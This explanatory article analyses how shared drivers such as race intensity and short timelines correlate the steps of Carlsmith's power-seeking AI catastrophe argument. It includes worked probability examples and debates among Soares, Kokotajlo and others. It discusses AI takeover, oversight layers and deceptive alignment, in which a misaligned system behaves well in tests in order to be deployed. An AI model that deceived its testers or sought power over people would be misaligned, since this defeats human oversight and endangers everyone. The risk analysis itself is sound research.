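# Common causes behind several steps of the AI catastrophe argument

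## The catastrophe argument and its steps

Some AI researchers and philosophers think that advanced artificial intelligence could permanently end human control over the future. In their usual argument, developers build AI systems that plan and act better than any person at some powerful tasks, the systems have goals that nobody intended, someone uses them anyway, and nobody corrects the failure while correction is still possible. The argument needs all of these steps to hold. The probability of that can be very different from what one would guess by looking at each step alone, because a single background condition (a "driver"), such as a fierce race between companies, may make several steps more likely, or several less likely, at once.

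### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave the argument a form that its critics still work from. The report, written at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, concerns what he calls APS systems, named after three properties. They have *advanced* capability, meaning they beat the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They do agentic *planning*, meaning they make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world. They have *strategic* awareness, meaning this model is reasonably accurate about what gaining or keeping power over people would bring. Power is useful for nearly any objective, so a system with the wrong objectives could have a reason to seek it even if nobody had trained the system to want power.

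Thorstad (2026) criticizes the argument in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* but keeps Carlsmith's six premises and labels them. The table lists these labels with Carlsmith's credences (subjective probabilities) from April 2021. Each credence assumes that all the premises above it are true.

| Premise | In plain words | Credence | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility | By 2070, people can build APS systems at a bearable cost | 65% | 65% |
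| Incentives | There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment Difficulty | It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Power-Seeking | Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
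| Disempowerment | This grows until practically all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe | That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith briefly explained most of his numbers. He chose 80% because narrow, specialised programs might do the work instead, leaving little need for APS systems. He gave Alignment Difficulty 40% because he saw considerations on both sides. Machine learning selects systems for how they behave, without direct control over their objectives, but testing should expose many problems early, and firms have reasons to avoid systems they cannot trust. On Power-Seeking, he expected smaller failures to come first and provoke some response, but he also expected the less careful developers to go ahead regardless and put pressure on the rest. A trillion dollars of damage, about six Hurricane Katrinas, would still fall far short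 of disempowering everyone.

Some of these reasons affect more than one step. Competition between developers affects both whether a doubtful system looks worth deploying and whether somebody deploys it. How well society responds to early accidents affects both Power-Seeking and Disempowerment. Neither factor is listed as a separate premise.

The product, about 5% by 2070, is out of date. Carlsmith revised it to above 10% in May 2022, and even that revision predates the AI agents that companies now sell. Anyone redoing the exercise today should probably start with higher values for Possibility and Incentives. Carlsmith also treated the numbers as rough. Low-end values for every premise gave about 1%, and high-end values gave about 40%. The spread narrowed when he instead drew each premise from a range of values, though he noted that this procedure misses certain kinds of correlation. The difference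 suggests how much dependence between the premises can matter, because setting them all high or all low amounts to assuming that they rise and fall together.

He also regarded the product as a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises were false, for instance if someone deployed a dangerous system by accident. He would have added a percentage point or two for such cases.

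### Four steps

The six premises reduce to four steps, which are enough for tracing what a driver does. Possibility and Incentives combine into *building*, meaning that people can make powerful agentic systems and have strong reasons to do so. Alignment Difficulty corresponds to *misalignment*, a system's disposition to act, and above all to seek power, in ways its developers did not intend. Power-Seeking corresponds to *deployment*, since the harm begins when someone puts such systems to use. Disempowerment corresponds to *missed correction*, meaning that nobody contains the failure before it is irreversible. In Carlsmith's 2021 estimates, building has a probability of 52%, misalignment 40%, deployment 65% and missed correction 40%, each given the steps before it.

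The fit is rough in places. Alignment Difficulty includes a condition about systems that look attractive to deploy, which belongs partly to deployment. Power-Seeking can fail because society reacts well to early accidents, which is a matter of correction.

The argument also requires misalignment serious enough that AI systems would accept the disempowerment of humanity to achieve their goals. Thorstad points out that a system that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned but would not cause a catastrophe. He thinks the leading arguments fail to show that AI agents would be misaligned in the more serious way. If he is right, the probability of the misalignment step is lower than Carlsmith's number, whatever the state of the drivers.

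The short form omits the Catastrophe premise because that premise is a value judgement. Carlsmith, loosely following the philosopher Toby Ord, defines an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures realistically open to human civilisation. One could deny that disempowerment would be such an event because sufficiently intelligent minds might converge on good goals, or because the AI systems that took over might be conscious and happy. Thorstad lists further grounds from moral philosophy, including the view that improving the lives of people who would otherwise never exist does not make the world better. A race between companies or a shortage of time changes how likely people are to lose control, but hardly changes how bad that loss would be.

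The difficulty of alignment has some influence on the value question too, since partly aligned systems might build a better future than systems with entirely alien goals. But this has little effect on the total. Even raising Carlsmith's 95% to 100% would increase the total only from 5.1% to 5.4%.

### Conditional probability and the chain rule

The conditional probability of A given B, written P(A | B), is the probability of A on the assumption that B is true. Its definition is a fraction:

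P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B)

Multiplying both sides by P(B) gives P(A and B) = P(B) × P(A | B), which an MIT OpenCourseWare lecture introduces as the multiplication rule. To extend it to a longer list, one treats everything multiplied so far as a single event and applies the rule again. Course notes from the University of Washington derive the general version, the chain rule, in just this way. For the four steps, with B for building, M for misalignment, D for deployment and C for missed correction, it reads:

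P(B, M, D, C) = P(B) × P(M | B) × P(D | B, M) × P(C | B, M, D)

This holds for any four events, whether or not they are independent. Suppose that a race between companies makes both misalignment and deployment more likely. A race is then more likely in worlds with misaligned systems, which raises P(D | B, M) above P(D), so the product already accounts for the race. A common cause is therefore not a flaw in Carlsmith's method. The error arises when a forecaster supplies something closer to P(D) instead of P(D | B, M). Thorstad states the premises without their conditions, which is fine for judging whether each is true, but multiplying credences in the premises as he states them would be a mistake.

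Carlsmith's own figures show how much the probability of one premise can depend on whether another holds. In an appendix, he shortens the argument to three premises and leaves out Incentives. He then gives Alignment Difficulty 35% instead of 40%, because fewer misaligned systems would look attractive to deploy without strong incentives. If strong incentives have a probability of 80%, and Alignment Difficulty has a probability of 40% with them, then it must have a probability of about 15% without them, since 0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.35. The numbers are too rough for the exact 15% to mean much, but it is clear enough that the premise is less likely without strong incentives.

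He recognized that people may condition badly. He wrote that it is hard to imagine really updating on the truth of the earlier premises, so "the premises may get treated as less correlated than they are". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had already named a broader version of this complaint the *multiple-stage fallacy*. In his account, people commit it when they split an outcome into many stages, give each a middling probability without updating enough on the earlier ones, overlook other routes to the same outcome, and multiply the probabilities to get a number that is far too small.

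Yudkowsky's main example came from American politics. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination, gave him a 50% chance of clearing each, and multiplied these to get about 2%. By the time Trump had cleared four of them, the same reasoning implied a 25% chance of clearing the last two, while prediction markets put it at 74%. The factors that had helped him clear the first four were evidently still helping him. Yudkowsky chose this example with hindsight, so it is weak evidence about how often the method fails.

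Jeff Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) made roughly that point. Yudkowsky had also criticized Kaufman's estimate of the chance that freezing bodies for later revival would work. Kaufman replied that his probabilities were already conditional, and that businesses routinely estimate sales in stages and do better than by guessing the total. He conceded that people find it really hard to reason as though they had watched three surprising things happen.

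Nate Soares, also of MIRI, made the same criticism of Carlsmith's report in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He noted that "reasonable uncertainty" about six stages gives a combined probability near 1.5% on almost any subject. Max Harms, another MIRI researcher, has since criticized a blogger's five-stage estimate of 2.6% on the same grounds, although the blogger had explicitly made each stage conditional on the earlier ones. Harms argues that people can state this condition and still fail to account for it in their estimates.

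Harms also has an example in which failing to update makes survival look too unlikely. Suppose humanity has to survive superintelligent AI in each of the next hundred years, and someone gives every year a survival probability of 99%. Multiplying these probabilities gives a 63% chance of disaster. But a world that has lived with superintelligence for many decades has very likely got it under control, and its risk in the next year should be far below 1%. Failing to update therefore makes any outcome written as a long list of requirements look too unlikely, whether that outcome is catastrophe or survival.

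### One driver, five steps

An invented example shows how large the error can get. A driver is present with probability 0.5. There are five steps, the same as the number of premises before the value judgement in Carlsmith's argument. Each step has probability 0.8 with the driver and 0.2 without it, and the steps are otherwise independent.

Each step on its own has probability 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. All five steps happen with probability 0.8⁵, about 33%, if the driver is present and 0.2⁵, about 0.03%, if it is absent. These two cases are equally likely, so the overall probability is their average, 16.4%. A forecaster who multiplied the five separate probabilities would get 0.5⁵, or 3.1%, less than a fifth of the correct figure.

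The chain rule gives the same result if the forecaster updates properly. Once the first step has happened, the probability that the driver is present rises from 0.5 to 0.8. The next step then has probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and if that step happens too, the driver's probability rises to about 0.94.

| Step | Probability that the driver is present, given the earlier steps | Probability of the step, given the earlier steps | All steps so far |
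|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 34% |
| 3 | 0.94 | 0.76 | 26% |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.79 | 21% |
| 5 | 0.996 | 0.80 | 16.4% |

Most of the updating happens in the first two steps. A forecaster who kept entering 0.5 in the third column would seem modest in each row but would be wrong by a factor of five by the last one.

Finding a driver is not always enough to overturn an estimate. If each step has probability 0.6 with the driver and 0.4 without it, the joint probability is only 4.4%, not much above the 3.1% for independent steps. The next table varies the strength of the driver and holds everything else fixed, including each step's overall probability of 0.5.

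| Probability of each step with / without the driver | Fifth step, given the first four | All five steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.50 | 3.1% |
| 0.6 / 0.4 | 0.57 | 4.4% |
| 0.7 / 0.3 | 0.69 | 8.5% |
| 0.8 / 0.2 | 0.80 | 16.4% |
| 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.90 | 29.5% |
| 1.0 / 0.0 | 1.00 | 50% |

In all these cases, the driver makes the steps more likely to happen or fail together. On average, two and a half of the five steps happen, with or without a driver. But a strong driver makes both "all five" and "none" much more common, and mixed results less common.

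The direction of the driver's effect on each step matters as much as its strength. If the driver lowers the probability of one of the five steps, from 0.8 when it is absent to 0.2 when it is present, and the other four steps are unchanged, the joint probability falls from 16.4% to 4.2%. If it lowers the probability of two steps in this way, the joint probability is 1.3%, which is less than the naive 3.1%. A condition that made misalignment more likely but also made people quicker to correct it could therefore leave the total about where it was, or even lower it.

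### The six drivers

Six background conditions are plausible candidates for this role. Carlsmith himself named timelines, takeoff and civilisational competence in the exchange with Soares.

- Short timelines: developers can build systems capable of causing the catastrophe within a few years, not decades.
- Fast takeoff: AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it in months or less.
- Intrinsic alignment difficulty: it is hard to give a capable AI the intended goals, however much time, effort and caution people bring to it.
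- Capability level: the most advanced systems of the moment are very good at the tasks that confer power.
- Race intensity: developers or states believe that they lose a great deal by being slower than a rival.
- Low civilisational competence: institutions are bad at noticing a danger, agreeing on it and acting in time.

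## Common causes, direct causal links and shared evidence

Each of the six drivers is a candidate common cause, a factor that influences two or more steps and so makes them happen together more or less often than they would by chance. Steps can also be correlated because one helps bring about another, because their definitions overlap, or because the same evidence bears on both. Multiplying the steps' separate probabilities gives the wrong answer in all of these cases, but the options for reducing the danger differ between them.

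### Common causes and screening off

The philosopher of science Hans Reichenbach stated the basic principle in *The Direction of Time*, published posthumously in 1956. He held that if two events, A and B, happen together more often than chance would suggest, so that P(A and B) > P(A) × P(B), then either one causes the other or some earlier event C causes both. Philosophers still argue about exceptions, especially in quantum mechanics, but the principle works well for ordinary events.

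The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) gives numbers for Reichenbach's example of a travelling theatre troupe. The leading man and the leading lady rarely fall ill, but they tend to fall ill on the same nights, because they eat at the same restaurants and the food is occasionally bad. In the example, the food is bad on 10% of nights. Each actor has an 80% chance of falling ill on those nights and a 10% chance on other nights, so each is ill on 17% of nights. If the illnesses were independent, both actors would be ill on 2.9% of nights, but they are both ill on 7.3%.

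Now suppose the manager knows that the food was bad. The leading lady's probability of illness is then 0.8, whether or not the leading man is ill. If the manager knows that the food was good, it is 0.1, again whether or not he is ill. Two events become independent once the state of their common cause is known, which Reichenbach called *screening off*. The manager can also reason from the illnesses back to the food. If both actors are ill, the probability that the food was bad rises from 10% to 88%, just as the driver in the five-step example became more likely with each step.

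Screening off offers a check on any list of drivers. If misalignment and deployment still tend to go together among futures with short timelines, either something else connects them, perhaps a race, or the category is too coarse. "Short timelines" might mean two years or eight, and both misalignment and missed correction are probably more likely with two, so the steps could remain correlated among futures that all count as short. Nobody can observe a large number of futures, but forecasters can at least apply this check to their own estimates.

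### When a driver raises the joint probability

For two steps and a driver that is either present or absent, there is a simple formula for the size of the effect. Let q be the probability that the driver is present. Let a₁ and a₀ be the probabilities of step A with and without it, and b₁ and b₀ those of step B. If the driver screens the steps off from each other, then:

P(A and B) − P(A) × P(B) = q(1 − q) × (a₁ − a₀) × (b₁ − b₀)

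For the theatre troupe, the right-hand side is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 0.044, which is the gap between 2.9% and 7.3%. The two differences multiply, so a driver that has a large effect on one step and almost none on the other creates little correlation. The factor q(1 − q) is largest when the driver has a 50% probability, and it is zero when the driver is certain. If everyone knows that developers are racing, the race no longer makes the steps correlated. It is still dangerous, but its effect should already be included in the separate probability of each step.

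The correlation is positive if the driver raises the probability of both steps, because the right-hand side of the formula is then above zero. A similar result holds for drivers that vary in degree and for any number of steps. If no step becomes less likely as the driver gets stronger, and the steps are independent given the driver's strength, then their joint probability is at least the product of their separate probabilities. This is Chebyshev's association inequality.

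The proof for two steps is short. Let f(X) and g(X) be the probabilities of the two steps when the driver has strength X. Draw two futures independently, with strengths X and Y. Whichever future has the stronger driver has at least as high a value of both f and g, so the two differences below never have opposite signs:

(f(X) − f(Y)) × (g(X) − g(Y)) ≥ 0

Multiplying this out and averaging over all pairs of futures gives 2E[f(X)g(X)] − 2E[f(X)]E[g(X)] ≥ 0, where E means the average. Because of screening off, E[f(X)g(X)] is the probability that both steps happen, while E[f(X)] and E[g(X)] are the probabilities of each step. To add a third step, we can treat the first two as a single step with probability f × g, which also never falls as the driver gets stronger.

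Harris (1960) proved a version of this result for many independent on-off factors, and Esary, Proschan and Walkup (1967) extended it to independent quantities of any kind. So the result covers several drivers, as long as they are independent and none of them makes any step less likely. It can fail for drivers that tend to exclude each other. If one driver promotes only misalignment, another promotes only missed correction, and the two are never present together, missed correction will tend to be less likely when misalignment occurs.

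A single driver can also make two steps less likely to occur together than independence implies, if it makes one more likely and the other less likely. Suppose a driver is present half the time. Misalignment has probability 0.8 when the driver is present and 0.2 when it is absent, missed correction has probability 0.2 and 0.8 respectively, and the two are independent given the driver's presence or absence. Each step has an overall probability of 0.5, so a forecaster who assumed independence would give the two together a probability of 0.25. The actual probability is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.16.

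### Direct links and overlapping definitions

A misaligned system might behave well during testing so that its developers will deploy it. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, describe this possibility, known as deceptive alignment, and say there is some tentative experimental evidence for it. In this case misalignment directly influences deployment, so the two steps would not be independent even if the timeline, the intensity of the race and every other background condition were fixed.

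Deception makes it more likely that a system is both misaligned and deployed, because it removes a negative correlation between the two that would otherwise protect people. Suppose that developers deploy 90% of the systems that behave well in tests and 30% of those that behave badly, and that 40% of systems are misaligned. If misaligned systems always behaved badly in tests, the probability that a system is both misaligned and deployed would be 0.4 × 0.3, or 12%. If they all concealed their misalignment perfectly, it would be 0.4 × 0.9, or 36%. Even then, misaligned systems would be no more likely to be deployed than aligned ones, which pass the same tests.

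Other correlations come from the wording of the argument. An APS system is agentic by definition. If a forecaster thinks APS systems are unlikely to be built because companies may not need agents, and then thinks misalignment is unlikely because AI systems may never become agents, the forecaster has counted the same doubt twice. The misalignment estimate should assume that the systems are agents.

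The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates such cases with a dartboard on which a small region lies entirely inside a larger one. Any dart that hits the small region also hits the large one, even if no common cause screens the two events off. Disempowerment is contained in Power-Seeking in much the same way, because AI systems could hardly take all power from humanity while causing less than a trillion dollars of damage. Carlsmith's 2021 estimates give a 13.5% probability that the argument reaches a trillion dollars of damage and a 5.4% probability that it reaches disempowerment. The probability of both is therefore also 5.4%, not the 0.7% that results from multiplying the two figures as though the events were independent.

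### Shared evidence

Carlsmith gives an example of a correlation that doesn't depend on causes or definitions. Someone predicts that you will win the lottery and that soon afterwards, on New Year's Day, lightning will strike you while a shark is eating you. Winning the lottery wouldn't cause the second event, but if you do win, you should start to worry, because whoever made the prediction seems to know something.

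Predictions about AI can gain support in the same way. If part of a pessimist's picture comes true, the rest becomes more credible, even if the parts have no causal connection. The arithmetic is the same as for a driver, with "this worldview is right" replacing "this driver is present". A forecaster's joint probability should include these correlations as well as causal ones.

This was a central issue in Carlsmith's exchange with Soares, published as *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. Soares thought that later steps should become much more probable once the earlier ones have happened. His causal reason was that a world that has already produced one or two of the surprises on the list probably contains some "underlying force" that makes the others likely. His evidential reason was that if the future follows stages that somebody named in advance, the process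 that picked out those stages probably has some predictive value.

Carlsmith agreed and suggested three factors that might play this role: a fast or concentrated takeoff, a general lack of civilizational competence, or "Eliezer [Yudkowsky] is right about stuff in general". Elsewhere in the exchange he added timelines. He thought a good argument should turn such factors into premises. For Trump's nomination, for example, one should ask directly how likely it is that Trump is a very effective campaigner.

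But what he called "absolute alignment easiness" seemed to him fairly uncorrelated, "in a metaphysical sense", with timelines and with the quality of society's response. The difficulty of the problem doesn't depend on when companies run into it or how well governments behave. He thought the best candidate for a link between these variables was epistemic, since Yudkowsky is more likely to be right about the others if he turns out to be right about one.

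Carlsmith is probably roughly right that the drivers are independent, but independent drivers can still make the steps dependent. Misalignment depends on whether developers solve the problem in the time they have, as well as on how hard it is. Soares made a similar point himself. He expected alignment to be too hard to finish between when one team has a sufficiently capable system and when somebody deploys one, but not harder than anything people had ever done.

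Suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard, and timelines are equally likely to be short or long, independently of how hard alignment is. Developers fail to align their systems if alignment is hard and timelines are short, and succeed otherwise, so the probability of misalignment is 25%. The probability of missed correction is 80% if timelines are short and 20% if they are long, or 50% overall. Multiplying the overall probabilities of the two steps gives 12.5%. But misalignment occurs only when timelines are short, so the true probability of both is 25% × 80%, or 20%. The two steps are correlated because both depend on timelines, even though timelines are unrelated to the difficulty of alignment.

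Soares's causal argument has a gap too. That an argument has many stages is no evidence that a force connects them, so someone has to name the force and show that it acts in the same direction on each stage. His evidential argument does not need this, and one can estimate its strength from the two men's own numbers for the three-premise version:

| Premise, given the ones above it | Soares | Carlsmith |
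|---|---|---|
| APS systems become possible and affordable by 2070 | 85% | 65% |
| Alignment is much harder than building systems that merely look safe | 95% | 35% |
| Deployed, misaligned systems disempower humanity | 95% | about 20% |
| All three | 77% | about 5% |

The 20% follows from Carlsmith's total of about 5%. For someone who thinks Soares and Carlsmith are equally likely to have the right picture, the correct answer is the average of their totals, 41%. Averaging their estimates for each premise and multiplying the averages gives 28%. The whole difference comes from shared evidence, because each man's estimates already include any causal links he believes in.

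Learning that the first premise is true would raise this person's confidence in Soares's picture only from 50% to 57%, because Carlsmith also thought the premise more likely than not. Learning that the second is also true would raise it to 78%. So the arrival of powerful AI agents is fairly weak evidence that alignment is hard, but evidence that alignment is hard should make a reader who trusts neither man completely much more worried about the rest of the argument.

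Soares also applied this style of argument to survival. Suppose that to survive, humanity needs all three of at least 20 years to prepare, an easy alignment problem and a competent research culture. Someone trying to be reasonably uncertain might give these probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which makes survival only 22.5% likely. Soares did not endorse the numbers, and Carlsmith objected that humanity might well survive without one of the three. The 22.5% figure also assumes that the three conditions are independent. They might be correlated, and a positive correlation would make survival more likely.

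### What people can change

A barometer falls before a storm because a drop in air pressure causes both, so forcing the mercury back up would not prevent the storm. Similarly, whether making one step of the argument less likely also makes the other steps less likely depends on why the steps are correlated.

| Reason the steps go together | Example | What people could do |
|---|---|---|
| Common cause | A race makes both misalignment and deployment more likely | Slow the race, which changes both steps |
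| Direct link | A misaligned system hides its goals in order to be deployed | Build tests that it cannot fool, which changes deployment |
| Overlapping definitions | Disempowerment already includes a trillion dollars of damage | Reword the premises, which changes only the calculation |
| Shared evidence | One success makes a pessimist's other predictions more credible | Find out whether the pessimist is right, which changes only the estimate |

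In the five-step example, the probability that the first two steps both happen is 34%. If governments could remove the driver, this would fall to 4%. If the same 34% came from doubt about whose worldview is right, there would be no driver to remove. Research might still show which worldview is right, which would help people decide what to do but would not change the danger itself.

### Four survival stories

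The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, turn the catastrophe argument around and ask how humanity might survive. They describe four layers of protection:

- *Technical plateau*: scientific barriers prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- *Cultural plateau*: humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- *Alignment*: extremely powerful systems exist, but their goals give them no reason to destroy humanity.
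- *Oversight*: people can reliably detect and disable any systems that do have such a reason.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four layers fail. The paper's time frame is a few thousand years, and "destruction" includes near-extinction and the loss of human autonomy, so its numbers are not directly comparable with Carlsmith's. P(doom), the probability of destruction, is the product of each layer's chance of failing given that the previous ones have failed. The paper calculates it for several imaginary forecasters. The layer columns show the chance that each layer succeeds if the ones before it fail.

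| Forecaster | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | P(doom) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The strong optimist's and the pessimist's estimates differ by a factor of nine on each layer and more than 6,500 on the total. Cappelen and colleagues conclude from the range of plausible cases that the strong optimist's view is hard to defend and that the risk is significant.

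The paper describes the challenges to the four stories as "structurally independent". Investment and steady progress count against a technical plateau, and competition counts against a ban. Alignment has to overcome conflicts over resources and control, while oversight has to be almost perfectly reliable even though every safety measure depends on fallible people and machines. Somebody who answers one of these arguments still has to answer the rest. But this does not make the *failures* independent, and much of what the paper says about the layers suggests that they are not.

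Competition is the paper's main reason for doubting that a ban could hold. It also comes up in the discussion of alignment, since companies will want AI workers that promote their interests at the expense of other companies'. It comes up again in the discussion of oversight, where developers with a perfectly safe system are tempted to give up a little control for a lot more power. The investment that makes a technical plateau unlikely also leads to wide use of AI, which makes a ban harder to impose. The paper acknowledges some overlap between alignment and oversight. Fallible safety measures threaten both, and systems in conflict with humanity are harder to oversee.

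In other cases, the success of one safeguard causes another to fail. In what the paper calls the Crucial Scenario, a safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a city. Because there is no disaster, nobody bans further research, and some years later a stronger system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. Here the early success of oversight causes the cultural plateau to fail.

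A single driver can both strengthen and weaken the same layer. Two critics of the paper, Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred, suggested that rapid automation would cause enough social unrest to make a ban politically possible. Cappelen and colleagues reply that rapid automation would also make economies more dependent on AI, and so make a ban harder. They say they are unsure how to weigh the two effects.

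The P(doom) calculation, like Carlsmith's, is sound as long as the probabilities really are conditional, but a reader of four separate challenges could easily judge each layer on its own. Suppose the moderate optimist's 50% is such a separate estimate, and a common cause, present half the time, gives every layer an 80% chance of failing when it is present and 20% when it is absent. If the layers otherwise fail independently, all four fail with probability 20.6%, more than three times the 6.25% in the table. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, also argues that, for someone with no reason to favour any outcome, the relationships between the layers make P(doom) higher than it first appears.

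Dung and Mai give a more extreme illustration. If ten safety techniques each fail with probability 0.1 and their failures are independent, all ten fail together only once in ten billion cases. If they always fail together, the probability is still 0.1, so the ten combined are worse than a single technique that fails with probability 0.01. Their exploratory analysis of seven alignment techniques found that the three that need the fewest extra resources, all of which build on the usual way of training language models, share nearly all their weaknesses. This is evidence of dependence *within* the alignment layer, though it rests on theoretical judgement rather than measurement.

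Positive correlation between failures raises the risk of catastrophe when several protections must all fail, but lowers it when any one of many failures would be fatal. Oversight may be the second kind of case, because it has to work for thousands of years across many different AI systems, and a single failure could be enough. Treating the failures as independent would then exaggerate the risk, as in Harms's hundred-year example.

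Dung, in *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*, argues that survival stories can give only an upper bound on the risk, because some ways of surviving may be missing from the list. For example, there might be many superhuman systems, each keeping the others from taking over. Cappelen and colleagues accept the point in principle but doubt that they have missed much. Arguments like Carlsmith's have the opposite weakness and give a lower bound, as Carlsmith recognized. Both bounds depend on the conditional probabilities being accurate. A forecaster who treats the layers as independent when they tend to fail together will get a P(doom) that is too low. This error could easily be larger than the one Dung describes, in which case the estimate would not be an upper bound.

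## Short timelines

This driver is the time until developers can build dangerous enough systems, but people also use the word *timelines* for other intervals. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) distinguishes the time until AI has certain capabilities from the time until it changes the physical world and the time until a point of no return, after which human decisions no longer affect the outcome. Of these, only the capability date can act as a driver, because a point of no return arrives only once the later steps have gone wrong.

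Short timelines raise the estimated risk because they make the first step more likely to happen before a given deadline and may leave people less prepared for the other three.

### The date and the deadline

The first premise in Carlsmith's argument has a deadline of 2070. It is true almost by definition if people can build APS systems in 2030, and false if that takes until 2080, however dangerous the systems are. With his other 2021 credences unchanged, becoming certain of this premise would raise his total probability of catastrophe from 5.1% to 7.9%. Much of that increase comes from the choice of 2070, because without a deadline, AI that arrived later would count too.

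This effect makes the steps correlated only if timelines also change the probabilities of the later steps. Suppose timelines are equally likely to be short or long. The first premise is certain if they are short and has a 50% probability if they are long. Once people can build the systems, the remaining steps have a combined probability of 15% with short timelines and 5% with long ones. The probability of catastrophe by 2070 is then 8.75%, while multiplying the overall probabilities would give 7.5%. If the remaining steps had a 10% probability in both cases, the two methods would agree.

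Short timelines link the first premise to the others less strongly than they did in 2021. If people will almost certainly be able to build APS systems by 2070 even in the slower scenarios, timelines barely affect that premise. They can still link misalignment, deployment and missed correction to each other.

### The Kokotajlo–Carlsmith exchange

In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the forecasting scenario *AI 2027*, told Carlsmith that Carlsmith's 5% estimate failed a sanity check. Kokotajlo gave a 60% chance that APS systems would exist by 2035. He thought anything under 30% was unreasonable and expected Carlsmith to accept at least 10%. He put the chance of catastrophe at about 50% if the systems arrived that early. Even with the 10% figure, the risk by 2035 would be 5%, which would leave none of Carlsmith's estimate for the following 35 years.

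Carlsmith objected mainly to the 50%. They disagreed about what an early date would do to each of the later steps.

| Step | Kokotajlo, if APS systems arrive by 2035 | Carlsmith's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | There will have been little time for alignment research | Alignment may not be that hard once people can build such systems |
| Deployment | There will be few warnings or none, and influential people will have had little time to take the danger seriously | Warnings are likely before or after 2035, and misaligned systems may not look attractive to deploy |
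| Missed correction | Institutions will be as incompetent as they are now, and AI will quickly become much more capable | Early arrival need not mean a fast takeoff, and present-day humanity has a better chance of preventing disempowerment |

Shorter timelines leave less time for alignment research, but how much this matters depends on how hard the problem is. If ordinary training is nearly enough, ten more years would add little. Carlsmith thought this possible, and suggested that selecting very strongly against visible power-seeking during training might achieve much of what is needed. Ten more years would also add little if the problem needed centuries of work. Timelines affect the risk of misalignment most if solving the problem takes about as long as people might plausibly have.

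The disagreement about deployment depended on whether to expect warning shots, which are harmful but survivable AI failures that show the danger before it becomes irreversible. Carlsmith had kept Power-Seeking at 65% partly because he expected such failures. Kokotajlo would have argued that there would be no warning shots in short timelines, and anyone who agreed would have to raise the 65% for those timelines.

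Kokotajlo cited governments' handling of COVID-19 as a reason to doubt that people would correct problems with AI. Even if warnings came, he expected people to patch the immediate problem while AI risk became a partisan dispute. Carlsmith agreed that COVID was an instructive example but was still more optimistic. Kokotajlo's argument also assumes that institutions would improve with more time. If they are more likely to get worse, longer timelines make a failure to correct problems more likely.

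Kokotajlo granted that whether AI systems try to deceive people, and whether they are willing to disempower humanity, are independent of timelines. But he thought they were more likely to be *able* to disempower humanity if AI arrived early, because he expected it to improve faster afterward. Short timelines could also make deception more likely to succeed, because people would have less time to develop methods for detecting it.

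### Comparing the two estimates

Carlsmith's figures imply a probability of catastrophe of about 8% if the first premise is true. The gap between this and Kokotajlo's 50% mostly reflects their disagreement about nearly everything that happens after APS systems arrive. It would exist even if both men thought the arrival date made no difference, so it doesn't show that short timelines make catastrophe six times as likely.

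Carlsmith's 8% is also an average over every arrival date up to 2070. Suppose he had divided his 65% into 20% for arrival by 2035 and 45% for arrival later. He could then have given catastrophe a probability of 8% for both early and late arrival, or 16% for early arrival and about 4% for late arrival. Both choices give a total of about 5%, but timelines affect the risk only under the second, where catastrophe is about four times as likely if arrival is early.

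Measuring the dependence requires comparing the same forecaster's estimates for different dates. *How does the level of existential risk posed by AGI depend on its arrival time?* (2022), a question on Metaculus, a website where many people submit forecasts, collects these estimates directly. AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. By October 2025 the forecast risk was 50% if AGI arrived in 2025–29, 28% for the 2030s, 16% for 2040–59 and 15% for the rest of the century. The question will not resolve until 2125, so forecasters have little incentive to get it right.

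Another forecaster, who put the overall risk at about 50%, thought the date mattered much less. Their estimates of the risk ran from 60% for arrival in the late 2020s to 45% for arrival after 2060. The forecaster based this view on three kinds of future in which people survive. In the first, alignment turns out to be fairly easy, so timelines hardly matter. In the second, survival depends on hard technical work, so more time helps. In the third, governments and companies also need to slow development down. The forecaster was unsure whether more time would help at all in this third case, because the developers leading a later race might care less about safety.

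### What a year of delay is worth

In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) guessed that a superintelligent AI built in 2022 would have a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of alignment research would reduce this by one percentage point, so the problem would take about 50 years to solve. On these assumptions, the risk would be 37% if superintelligence arrived in 2035 and 2% if it arrived in 2070, a steeper decline than in either set of forecasts above.

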